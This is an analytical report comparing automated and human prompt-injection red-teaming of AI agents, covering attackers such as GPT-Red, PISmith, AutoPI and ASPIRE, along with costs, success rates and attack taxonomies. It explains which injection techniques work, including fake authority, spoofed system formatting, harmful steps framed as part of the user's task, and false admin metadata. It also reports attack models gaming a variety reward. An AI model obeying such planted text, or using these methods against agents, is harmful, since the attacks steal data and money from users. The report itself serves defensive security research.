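PISmith made ten queries for each of the 1,700 test cases, while PAIR averaged 43.8. PISmith also used 15,000 queries in training, so at those rates its total falls below PAIR's after about 444 cases. It also broke far more cases. Counting training, it needed about 19 queries per broken case, compared with more than 200 for PAIR.

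These figures exclude the computing power used to train and run the attack models. The tests also used tasks that need only one reply from the target, such as answering questions and summarizing documents. Agents cost more to run, and they are harder to attack because the attack must get the target to choose the right tool and fill in details such as an account number. Against an agent based on GPT-5-nano, a small 2025 model, PISmith succeeded in 38% of AgentDojo scenarios within ten attempts. The rate rose to 75% when Yin and colleagues added training scenarios from a second benchmark, AgentDyn.

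### Climbing the Hill

PISmith can learn more from rare successes, but it can't learn if every attack fails. Attackers trained with PISmith and RL-Hammer directly against Luna and Terra, two models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family from mid-2026, failed in all 560 AgentDyn scenarios.

Climbing the Hill uses PISmith to train one attacker against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra, each more robust than the last. With ten attempts per scenario, the finished attacker broke 93.8% of the scenarios against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

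The attacker's success depends on which models it trains against first. When Yin and colleagues skipped Luna, the attacker broke only 1.6% of scenarios against Terra. Training it on GPT-4o-mini rather than GPT-5-nano before Luna lowered its success rate against Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%.

Examples of the attacks suggest why. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attack model learned to order the agent to abandon the user's task, which a robust target recognizes as an attack. Against GPT-5-nano, it learned to keep the user's task and add the harmful action as a required first step. Training on Luna and Terra made these attacks calmer in tone and more like a routine description of the work.

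To check quickly whether the attacker is ready for the next target, the researchers stop updating it and have it make ten attempts at each of the 180 training scenarios. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After training on Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, enough for it to keep learning.

With PISmith's standard settings of ten passes through the scenarios and 15 attacks per scenario, each training stage would take 27,000 target runs. The test would take one-fifteenth as many runs as a training stage that might not improve the attacker at all.

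### GPT-Red and its forerunner

OpenAI trains its attackers on a much larger scale. In December 2025, it described an attacker it had trained against the agent in its Atlas browser. In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The company says this attacker could steer an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated attacks could only make an agent output a particular phrase or make a single tool call.

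GPT-Red followed in July 2026. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained on tasks such as browsing, reading email and writing code. It learned through self-play, in which the attacker and its targets train together. Wallace and colleagues call these targets defenders. One round has seven steps, shown here with an invented example:

1. The software picks an environment and a defender. In this environment, a user asks an office agent to find an invoice.
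2. It picks a place where an outsider could plant text and a harmful goal. Here, GPT-Red controls the body of one email and has to make the agent send a password to a stranger.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time, and the software discards the results of the earlier tries.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid, for instance that it changes only the body of the email. An invalid attack earns nothing.
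5. The software puts the final attack in the email, and the defender continues from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the agent sends the password. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finding the invoice.
7. The training algorithm updates both models.

Without the validity check, GPT-Red could learn to win by changing things a real attacker couldn't, such as the format of the email tool's output. The defender has to finish the user's task because an agent that ignored every email would be safe but useless.

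As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In smaller experiments with the same method, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist an approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better at breaking almost every version of the defender, including the early ones, so they had not simply swapped old attacks for new ones.

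### Why GPT-Red trains against several defenders

An attacker trained against a single defender can collect every reward by repeating one trick that works. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks. A group of defenders that resist different kinds of attack makes it harder to rely on a few tricks, because the attacker has to query each defender to find its weaknesses.

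Wallace and colleagues trained one early attacker against nine defenders with fixed parameters. They then tried the attacks that worked on each defender against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders.

An attack model that has memorized one target's weaknesses may be useless once the developer fixes them, but one that can look for weaknesses is easier to reuse because it has a better chance against a target it has never seen.

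### What privileged access adds

GPT-Red has access to full records of test runs (trajectories) and the probabilities that the defender assigned to each word or piece of a word (token likelihoods). Outsiders often lack this feedback. The earlier Atlas attacker could read reasoning that OpenAI hides from users.

A trajectory can show why an attack failed. If the defender recognized the planted text as an attack, the attacker needs to disguise it better. If the defender tried to obey but used the wrong email address, the attacker needs to write clearer instructions.

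Token likelihoods can reveal progress that a yes-or-no result misses. Suppose revising an attack raises the chance that the defender starts writing the harmful command from 0.01% to 1%. Both versions would probably fail a single test, but the likelihoods show which one to develop further.

Outsiders often lack this help. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) train another attack model with two signals: whether the harmful action happened, and whether the agent also finished the user's task. An attacker who steals money can see whether it has arrived, but generally needs their own test environment to learn whether the agent also finished the user's task. An outsider may therefore need many more attempts than OpenAI to find the same attack.

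OpenAI's own search can also take more runs of the defender than the number of submitted attacks suggests. In one example, GPT-Red wrote a script that tested five versions of a direct injection five times each. Four versions worked every time, and it submitted one of them. Counting only the submitted attack would leave out at least 25 runs.

Those extra runs can still be worth the money. In an experiment with an attacker that had no special training, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack repeatedly worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the budget was large.

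### The Codex test

To see what training added, Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks not included in GPT-Red's training. The target was OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini. Both attackers could choose which task to try next and apply what they learned from one task to another. Each made three separate runs through the set.

On the easy tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress for the same number of tokens. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder tasks, while GPT-Red kept breaking more of them.

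A company that only wants to find the easy weaknesses may therefore gain little from training its own attacker. The case for training depends on how much it is worth to find the rest. Ten tasks are too few to estimate how many weaknesses usually remain, and the comparison counts only the attackers' tokens, leaving out the cost of training GPT-Red and of running Codex.

### The vending-machine test

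OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by Vendy, an agent from the company Andon Labs. Vendy talks with customers on Slack, keeps track of stock, sets prices and orders products. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation of it, where GPT-Red could send attacks and see the agent's tool calls. It had three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed;
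- have the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50;
- cancel another customer's order.

After practicing in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live agent and achieved all three. It added false metadata to its message so that Vendy would take it for a trusted administrator.

Failed attempts in the simulation could not alert staff, whereas a long series of strange messages on the real Slack channel could have done so before any attack worked. A criminal would also have to build or obtain a simulation, which would add to the cost of the attack. The test involved only one live agent, which the simulation matched closely. Attacks practiced on a rougher copy might work less often on the real agent.

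### Spreading the cost of training

Wallace and colleagues say that training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI gives no dollar figure. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and the comparison excludes the cost of developing that model.

Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. If they are right, neither Google nor Anthropic had published details of a larger one by July 2026, though either could have an attacker it hasn't described. Wallace and colleagues place Google's 2025 research on defending Gemini among earlier work that used either attackers without special training or attackers trained on narrow goals in a few environments.

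Suppose training costs F, and the attacker then succeeds S times against each of m targets. Training adds F/(mS) to the marginal cost of each success, c/p. Using the attacker against four targets instead of one cuts the training cost per success by three-quarters.

For a small attacker, part of F has a published estimate. Wang and colleagues say that training one typically takes a large number of target queries, perhaps 10,000, which can cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. This covers only the target's fees. The table below uses $100 and an invented figure of 500 successes per target:

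| Number of targets | Training cost per success, one attacker for all | Training cost per success, new attacker for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 5 | $0.04 | $0.20 |
| 20 | $0.01 | $0.20 |

Wang and colleagues contrast the $100 with the roughly $20 they spent on PIMiner's strategy library. But the library would have cost about $147 at list prices, so PIMiner's advantage comes more from being able to reuse the library on many targets than from a low initial cost.

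Researchers disagree about whether a trained attacker can be reused against other targets. Wang and colleagues argue that such attackers often transfer poorly. Yin and colleagues got better results with Climbing the Hill. They took the attacker that had finished its training on Terra and tested it on six models it had never trained against. With ten attempts per scenario, its success rate ranged from 21.8% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% against a DeepSeek model. But in Damianakis and Psounis's tests, described above, Climbing the Hill succeeded in only five of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, one more than a fixed attack.

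A shared attacker can also have a higher marginal cost, because it may succeed less often on a new target. The attacker trained on Terra needed about 5.5 attempts per success against Terra, but about 34 against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in that family. Each attempt against Sol costs considerably more, too. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against Sol, but the attacker's occasional successes suggest that this could work.

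Training the attacker further on the new target can bring the number of attempts per success back down. When Yin and colleagues continued training the same attacker against Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, its success rate per attempt rose from 14.2% to 61.9%, which cut the average from about 7 attempts per success to 1.6. If the extra training took 27,000 runs, as estimated above for one stage, the attacker would need about 5,000 successes to save that many runs. Retraining may therefore be worthwhile for a developer who needs thousands of examples to train a model, but a tester who needs only a few should use the old attacker.

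The extra training also helped against the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, where the retrained attacker succeeded in 45.4% of attempts and the old one in 6.7%. The retrained attacker therefore needs almost 13 fewer attempts per success. If the training took 27,000 runs, as assumed above, about 2,100 successes against version 1.3 would save as many runs as the training used, even if nobody used the attacker on version 1.2.

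OpenAI has paid to train several attackers, which it has used on several generations of models. Before GPT-Red, it trained a series of increasingly strong forerunners, using more computing power over time. The paper says that OpenAI used these forerunners in training every production model since GPT-5.2, while the announcement says since GPT-5.3.

GPT-Red may also lose value because OpenAI uses it to strengthen its models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model now resists most of them, so GPT-Red will probably find fewer weaknesses in later models unless it gets more training. Training a new version from GPT-Red instead of an ordinary model might be cheaper. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, but this also prevents other companies from sharing the cost. Yin and colleagues have released the code for Climbing the Hill, so both other companies and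 criminals can reuse the method.

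## Direct comparisons of humans and machines

Only a few studies have tested people and attack software on the same targets. People did slightly better in October 2025, while OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-Red did much better than people. The targets and the software had changed by then, but the studies also defined "attacker" and "success" differently.

### The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*

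Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with over 500 participants and compared the results with those of their evolutionary search. Contestants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios against ten models and five defenses. The models had pseudonyms, and contestants didn't know whether a defense was in place.

The top seven contestants shared $14,600 in prizes ranging from $8,000 for first place to $250 for seventh. The organizers also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so contestants had a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked.

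The contest and the search overlapped in 29 scenarios, each with a particular model and defense:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Evolutionary search, up to 800 attempts per scenario | 69% |
| The other two contestants who tried all 29 | less than 69% |

The best person beat the search by about 22 scenarios to 20, out of 29. The contest used one pair of user task and attacker's goal for each defense, so the 29 scenarios seem to use only about five such pairs. An attacker who happened to be good at one pair would gain several scenarios at once. Because the margin was small, a different selection of pairs could easily have reversed the order.

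The crowd's perfect score depends on counting a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. If 100 people each had a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. The search had only one run per scenario, although Nasr and colleagues found that its results varied a lot between runs. If each new run had a 30% chance of breaking each of the nine scenarios the first run missed, four more runs would break about seven of them, bringing the total to about 27 out of 29.

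Nasr and colleagues give several reasons why attempts by people and machines are hard to compare:

- Contestants range from experts to beginners and people who submit spam, so the average contestant may make people look weaker than they are.
- Software makes far more attempts, but it may still take less time to find a working attack.
- People put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the search treats all of them alike.

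The contest's results show that an average over contestants can be unreliable. In one Slack scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense, and 23.8% succeeded with a filter called PromptGuard. A filter shouldn't make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who took part in each version and how much they had practiced.

The two sides also got different help. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score. Contestants didn't get that score, but they could appeal to a human judge if the automatic check rejected an attack.

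The search probably cost less than the human red teaming. If its 20 successes took about 50 attempts each and its nine failures used all 800, it ran the target about 8,200 times. At $0.05 per run, the price assumed in earlier examples, that comes to $410, or about $20 per broken scenario, excluding the cost of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the attacks. The top seven prizes alone come to about $500 for each of the 29 scenarios, although they also paid for attacks on scenarios outside the comparison.

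### GPT-Red on a copy of the IPI Arena

OpenAI built an internal copy of the IPI Arena and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 there. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded "on 84% of scenarios compared to 13% for humans". News coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* repeated both numbers as shares of scenarios.

In the paper, Wallace and colleagues call the same measure "average ASR", which suggests an average over attacks, and they describe a later test in the same setting as an average across attempts. This wording alone doesn't establish how they calculated the measure, because in another experiment they use ASR for the share of cases in which at least one attack works.

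Data from the original contest can be used to check the human figure of 13%. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from the contest's successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. It has 109 attacks that broke GPT-5.1, so contestants as a group must have broken that model in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. Unless OpenAI's copy differs greatly from the original, 13% can't be the share of scenarios that people broke. It also can't be the contest's success rate per attempt, which was no higher than 8.5% for any model.

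That leaves two likely explanations for the 13%. It could be the success rate of attacks that contestants submitted for judging, which were only a quarter of their attempts and probably the more promising ones. Or OpenAI could have replayed stored human attacks on GPT-5.1 and measured how many worked. A replay fits the paper's description better, since OpenAI started with a dataset of human-written attacks, removed them and had its models write new ones.

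A replay of earlier attacks would put the human attackers at a serious disadvantage. Only 4% of the attacks in the benchmark came from successes against GPT-5.1. If OpenAI used that benchmark, most of the human attacks it tested had been aimed at other models, while GPT-Red could practice on GPT-5.1 itself.

The text also doesn't give the total number of tries for either side, so the 84% and 13% can't be converted into costs per success. Contestants averaged four attempts per submission, and GPT-Red also tested its attacks before submitting one. An appendix plots GPT-Red's success against the number of practice calls.

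People may have broken most scenarios even though their attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average. If all scenarios were equally hard, 20 human attacks on each would break 94% of them. The real share would be lower because some scenarios are harder than others. The gap between the success rate per attack and the share of scenarios broken matters less for GPT-Red. If it made the same number of attacks on each scenario, its average success rate of 84% means it broke at least 84% of them.

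OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 without the special training. When it wrote a single attack with no access to the target, its average success rate roughly matched that of people. It did better when it could practice on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The human average includes beginners, so the test doesn't show how GPT-Red compares with the best contestants.

GPT-Red may also have trained against its target, GPT-5.1. The scenarios were new to it, but its training had covered a range of OpenAI's earlier models, possibly including this one. For the contestants, GPT-5.1 was labelled with a random pseudonym and appeared only in the second of the contest's two main waves.

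Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The Arena can't test this, since each scenario fixes the attacker's goal and where the text goes. For example, a person might notice that an agent also reads the names of attached files, but a scenario that only has attackers fill in an email body wouldn't show whether they could find this.

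### Automated and manual attacks on Crucible

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied a much larger number of attempts. Their data comes from Crucible, a free site where the company Dreadnode hosts AI security puzzles. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

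These are the shares of cases in which a user eventually solved a given puzzle. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. Mulla and colleagues counted a case as automated if the user automated any part of the work, which was true of 347 cases (about 5%). A person still chose the puzzle and set up the automation. The study therefore compares people who automated with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about how an attack generator performs alone.

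Automation looks worse on other measures:

| Measure | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Cases solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Attempts per solved case, estimated | about 50 | about 260 |
| Median time to solve | 1.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes |

The estimates in the middle row are rough because the published figures conflict. Mulla and colleagues report 868 automated sessions averaging 472.5 attempts each, or about 410,000 in total, which is almost twice the number of attempts in the whole dataset. The table instead uses their average of 8 attempts per manual session and counts the rest as automated. Some manual sessions belong to users who also automated, but moving them would only widen the gap.

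The higher success rate may also have little to do with automation. People who write a script have usually decided to keep going, while those who give up after five attempts almost always count as manual users. For example, persistent users might solve 70% of puzzles by either method, and other users 20%. If everyone who automates is persistent, and so are 55% of those who don't, the success rates would be 70% for automated users and 47.5% for manual users. These rates almost exactly match what Mulla and colleagues found, although automation makes no difference in this example.

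Self-selection also affects the times. People rarely write a script for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes, so the manual solutions include most of the easy ones. Mulla and colleagues point this out and add that users are more likely to automate hard puzzles. This could hide some of automation's advantage. On the puzzle deeptweak, nine of the 16 users who automated succeeded, while none of the 17 who did not automate did.

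Puzzles also differ from deployed agents. On Crucible, the user typically attacks a chatbot directly, for example to extract a secret string. The site confirms a correct answer, and users can fail hundreds of times without consequences, as in one automated session that succeeded after 613 failed attempts. An attacker who plants text in an email may never see the agent's response, and sending hundreds of suspicious emails would probably alert someone. The attack must also get the agent to use its tools correctly while it works on someone else's task. A script that is good at getting past a chatbot's rules by repeated guessing may be of little use for that.

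### Attempts, hours and the age of the generator

People generally need fewer attempts than software, but software makes attempts much faster. In tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, Damianakis and Psounis used two GPUs to make about 100 AutoPI attempts per minute. Reflection's staff, whose testing was described earlier, made about 21 attempts an hour, which AutoPI would make in 13 seconds. PIMiner made only about two attempts per minute, still almost six times the human pace. Nearly all of these attempts failed, though.

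Human times can also be misleading. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave language models 70 Crucible puzzles with the same descriptions and starter code that people get. They report that models were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard puzzles, finishing in minutes what took people hours or days.

The earlier Crucible study measured the time from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including nights and other breaks. By this measure, manual solvers took an average of 1,493 hours, or about two months, on the hardest puzzle. If Dawson and colleagues measured human times in the same way, much of the 5,000-fold advantage reflects time when people weren't working.

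The choice of model also made a large difference in AIRTBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, solved 43 of the 70 puzzles, while Llama 4, a smaller open model, solved seven. Someone comparing people with "AI" could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these two models, both now old, they chose.

For the same reason, the narrow human win in October 2025 no longer reflects what software can do. That comparison used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the automated attacks, and by July 2026 a single unaided attack from GPT-5.5 was about as good as the average human one. However, the human attacks in OpenAI's comparison date from late 2025, and contestants might have done better after seeing several more months of new techniques.

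### The closest thing to a fair test

A fair test would give people and software equal budgets and the same targets, and the judges would not know whether a person or software wrote each attack. None of the studies above did this. The closest is *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), which tested a defense that turns untrusted text into an image before the agent reads it.

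Seven experts, hired for a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000 ($139 an hour), attacked four models in AgentDojo's banking environment. They could see the agents' replies and tool calls. Two kinds of software also attacked banking scenarios. One used reinforcement learning to write short additions to a fixed attack, and the other was a language model that wrote, tested and revised whole attacks.

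Zhang and colleagues then took every attack that any of the three had found and replayed it on six models, with and without the defense. This made the comparison fairer, because every attack faced the same targets under the same conditions. Without the defense, the combined attacks broke 97.6% of the banking scenarios on Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model. Fixed attacks had succeeded only 1.5% of the time on the same model in a broader AgentDojo test.

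Combining the attacks makes sense for testing a defense, since a criminal could use any of them. But the combined result doesn't show whether the experts found attacks that the software missed, or whether the $20,000 would have been better spent on more computing.

### Designing a fair comparison

At the rate Zhang and colleagues paid, $20,000 buys 144 hours of expert time. Experts working at the pace of Reflection's staff would make about 3,000 attempts in that time, at almost $7 each. At $0.05 per agent run, the same money buys 400,000 automated attempts, not counting the cost of writing the attacks. Limiting the software to 3,000 attempts would therefore take away its main advantage, which is that it can make many more attempts on the same budget.

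The budget has to cover everything each side uses. For people, that includes recruitment and management as well as wages. For software, it includes fees for the target, computing, and any models whose cost a subscription would otherwise hide. Damianakis and Psounis's comparison at equal compute is a partial example of this approach, but it had no human testers and did not set equal budgets for Haiku 5.5, where fees for the target matter most.

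Training is the hardest cost to assign, because the owner of a trained attack model may reuse it on many products. The organizers could report two results, one including the full cost of training and one including only a share.

To compare humans and machines directly, organizers should have both attack the same fixed versions of the same agents, in scenarios neither has seen. The organizers should assign the scenarios, since people who choose their own will favor those they expect to break. If one side breaks 50% of its scenarios and the other 70%, about 90 scenarios per side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gap as small as the one between 69% and 75% would take almost 900 per side. Fewer would probably be enough if both sides attacked the same scenarios.

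For each of the 90 scenarios, the experts would have about an hour and a half, and the software would have about 4,400 attempts. The evolutionary search usually stalled within 200 attempts, so restarting it about 20 times would work better than continuing a single run.

People and machines should also get the same instructions and feedback. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that earlier exercises gave to people and to AI agents. People usually worked through simple interfaces and had to decide for themselves how to attack, while agents got detailed descriptions of methods. Agents also received evaluations during the search, while people's attacks were typically evaluated afterward. If only the agents get feedback after each attempt on how close they came, the test partly measures the value of that feedback.

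The organizers could judge the attacks blindly by mixing them together and replaying each one several times. A program would check whether the agent took the harmful action. Human judges would see what the agent did but not the planted text, which might reveal whether a person or a machine wrote it. Whether an attack is new is harder to judge blindly, because someone has to read the planted text.

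The test should also include a third group with the same budget, in which people direct an attack generator. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but in their data, users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their puzzles, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Users may have switched methods because they were stuck, which would make the combination look worse than it is. Assigning people to methods at random would remove that problem.

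## How many different attacks each method finds

A generator with a high success rate may have found only a few different attacks, because a trick counts every time it works.

Suppose a tester plants an email that claims to come from the user's boss and gets an agent to forward an invoice to a stranger. An attack that rephrases the same claim differs only in wording. An email disguised as an automatic error message, with forwarding the invoice as the fix, uses a new technique. Planting the text in the title of a calendar event gives the attack a new route into the system, and getting the agent to delete the invoice does a new kind of harm.

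### Measures of novelty

Researchers measure differences in wording with an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The average distance between pairs of lists shows how varied a set of attacks is. The Vendi score turns the same information into an effective number of different attacks. For a hundred attacks, it ranges from 1 if they are all copies of one attack to 100 if they are all completely unrelated.

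A generator can raise these scores without finding a new kind of attack. Damianakis and Psounis report that when RL-Hammer's developers rewarded attack models for variety, the models tended to game the reward. They could make old attacks look new just by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant opening words.

Technique coverage is the share of techniques on a fixed list for which a method found at least one working attack. Packing several techniques into one text raises this share, because all of them count even if only one fooled the agent. Changing the text's capitalization has no effect. Techniques that aren't on the list don't count.

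*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra et al., 2026) counts unique combinations of a consequence, an injection method and an environment (the place where the attacker's text sits). A generator could inflate this count by giving one harm two names, so ASPIRE's instructions forbid it from using synonyms for harms it has already claimed. A known attack in a new environment still counts as a new vulnerability. That makes sense for a developer who has to protect each environment separately, even though the attacker may not have learned anything new.

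### The PIAtlas taxonomy

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sort injections by how the attacker builds the text, not by what the attacker wants or where the text appears. They start from a fixed request, such as having an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address, and ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the agent comply. AutoPI works through their taxonomy, PIAtlas.

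In their simplified account, a model makes six decisions about an instruction it finds: how to read the text, which source it came from, how it ranks against other instructions, how strong the reasons to comply are, what the situation is, and what form the reply should take. Each class of attack interferes with one of these decisions. The examples below are invented.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
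|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Make sending the notes a step in the user's task | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Format the request like a system message | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | Write the request in another language | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Say that a manager needs the notes urgently | 7 | 32 |
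| Scenario framing | The situation | Tell the agent that it is in a simulation | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | Dictate how the reply must begin | 3 | 18 |

That makes 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, one of which AutoPI adds to the published list. Written rules settle borderline cases. For instance, a claim of authority counts as social engineering in ordinary prose but as structural spoofing in a fake system tag. One attack can belong to several classes. Damianakis and Psounis labeled attack templates from existing datasets, and the median template combines three techniques from two classes.

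The PIAtlas paper describes its count of six attack classes as approximate. To qualify as a seventh class, an attack would have to work through a part of the text that none of the six covers, appear in at least three independent sources and require a different defense. The paper compares PIAtlas with 44 earlier classification schemes, and none of their 1,488 categories needed a new class. This is weak evidence that attackers have run out of ideas, because classes this broad can include most new attacks.

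### Techniques that each generator found

On Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI's full sweep found working attacks with 31 of the 34 techniques. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios but covered only 21 techniques. The table comes from longer runs than the earlier equal-compute comparison, so PIMiner and Climbing the Hill have higher success rates here.

| Generator | Scenarios broken | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Techniques in a sample of 98 successes |
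|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, list without rewrites | 24.4% | 26 | 54 | 21.3 |
| PIMiner | 65.4% | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 87.4% | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2%, without Workspace | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |
| AutoPI, seed strategy | 68.2% | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |

To get these counts, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label the first successful attack on each broken scenario three times, and they counted a technique if at least two labels agreed. The model's safety filter blocked some of the labeling, which removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's, so the coverage figures for both may be slightly too low.

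Even the count of 21 techniques overstates the variety of attacks in Climbing the Hill. More than 99% of its successful attacks claim authority, more than 99% present the harmful goal as a step in the user's task, and 95% argue that the agent is obliged to comply. Only one uses scenario framing. By comparison, no technique appears in more than 72% of the successful attacks in AutoPI's full sweep.

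AutoPI missed three techniques that worked for another generator: splitting the instruction into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion. The other generators missed six that worked for AutoPI, including encoded text, switching languages and fiction. Together, the four generators made all 34 techniques work at least once on this model.

### Is AutoPI's lead real?

A method with more successes has more chances to produce a rare technique. That can't explain AutoPI's lead, because its full sweep had only about 400 successes, fewer than PIMiner or Climbing the Hill. Damianakis and Psounis also compared the generators on equal numbers of successes, using random samples of 98 from each and averaging over thousands of draws. AutoPI still came first, but its lead over PIMiner fell from nine techniques to 2.5.

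The lead shrinks partly because about a quarter of AutoPI's successes are copies of the fixed attack it tries first. On scenarios that this attack doesn't break, samples of 132 successes contain an average of 26.0 techniques for AutoPI and 20.8 for PIMiner.

The order reverses in very small samples. With eight successes each on the IPI Arena, PIMiner shows 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. A PIMiner attack combines about five techniques, while an AutoPI attack has fewer than two. On AgentDojo, AutoPI leads only from about 60 successes. The labels record which techniques are in the text, not which ones made the attack work, so a developer would have to remove the techniques from a successful five-technique attack one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

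A more serious objection is that the measurement is circular. AutoPI generates its attacks from PIAtlas, which is also used to measure the result, and the same two people created both. A generator that works through a list of 34 techniques should cover more of them than one without access to the list.

Damianakis and Psounis reply that the labeling model was given only the text of each attack, not which generator wrote it or which technique was intended. The labels seem to depend on the text, since only 73% of the sweep's successful lines were labeled with the sub-technique AutoPI had specified. Their reply addresses biased labeling, but not the choice of a list that suits AutoPI.

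Their other reply is to measure variety by text distance instead of with the list. In samples of 98 attacks, the results depend on the encoder. With the encoder they also used in their work on PIAtlas, AutoPI has a slightly higher average distance than PIMiner (0.47 against 0.45), and the two have equal Vendi scores. With a different encoder, PIMiner leads. On the scenarios that the fixed attack doesn't break, AutoPI leads with both encoders.

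AutoPI's attacks are therefore probably more varied than the other generators', but by less than the figures of 31 and 22 suggest. A test using a list that someone else wrote would be more convincing, but Damianakis and Psounis haven't run one.

### ASPIRE's search for new harms and routes

AutoPI, PIMiner, AutoDojo and Climbing the Hill all attack scenarios in which someone else has chosen the harmful goal and the place for the planted text. ASPIRE, from Google, chooses both for itself:

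1. It studies the agent's tools and lists places where outsiders could plant text, actions that could do harm, and possible paths between them.
2. An "explore" model proposes tests of harms and paths that it hasn't yet confirmed. An "exploit" model repairs near misses and tries to extend attacks that work.
3. Another model writes the planted text and an innocent user request that will lead the agent to read it.
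4. The software runs the agent and checks whether the harm occurred and whether the planted text caused it.
5. The result updates the map of paths, and the next round begins.

He and colleagues ran eight rounds, with up to eight tests from each of the two models per round. The target agent used Gemini 3.7 Flash. They also tried the search with only one of the two models:

| Search | Success rate per test | Unique vulnerabilities |
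|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only search started from promising candidates in the first step, not from attacks that had already worked. It had a higher success rate than the other single-model search but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. If both ran the same number of tests at the same price, the exploit-only search would cost about 12% less per success but 3.4 times as much per unique vulnerability.

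Some of these attacks would be impossible in a test that fixes the attack's location and goal. In one, the attack text was the title of a Slack channel with no messages, and the agent invited outsiders to the workspace. In another, an agent working on GitHub registered an attacker's access key during what looked like a routine deployment, which gave the attacker lasting access to private code.

However, the 96 vulnerabilities ASPIRE found involve 43 kinds of consequence and only six injection methods. ASPIRE mostly found new consequences of a few methods, while AutoPI found many methods for reaching goals that others had set. A company would need both kinds of search to find new consequences and new methods.

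ASPIRE's success rates also aren't comparable with those of the other generators. ASPIRE can choose goals the agent is likely to carry out and write user requests that make the attack easier, so a high rate partly reflects easier tests.

Counting unique vulnerabilities can change which defense looks best. On AgentDojo, PIGuard lowered ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request hidden to detect actions that don't depend on the request, lowered the rate only to 51.0%. But across AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn, MELON removed 18 of the 96 unique vulnerabilities, while PIGuard removed 12. All six injection methods still worked against both defenses.

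### Why successful attackers repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning can eliminate a good technique just because another is slightly better. Suppose an attack model uses two techniques equally often, one that works 30% of the time and one that works 25%. The average success rate is 27.5%, so the better technique tends to score above average and the other below, and each update makes the better one more common. The average rises toward 30%, and the weaker technique stays below it and gradually disappears.

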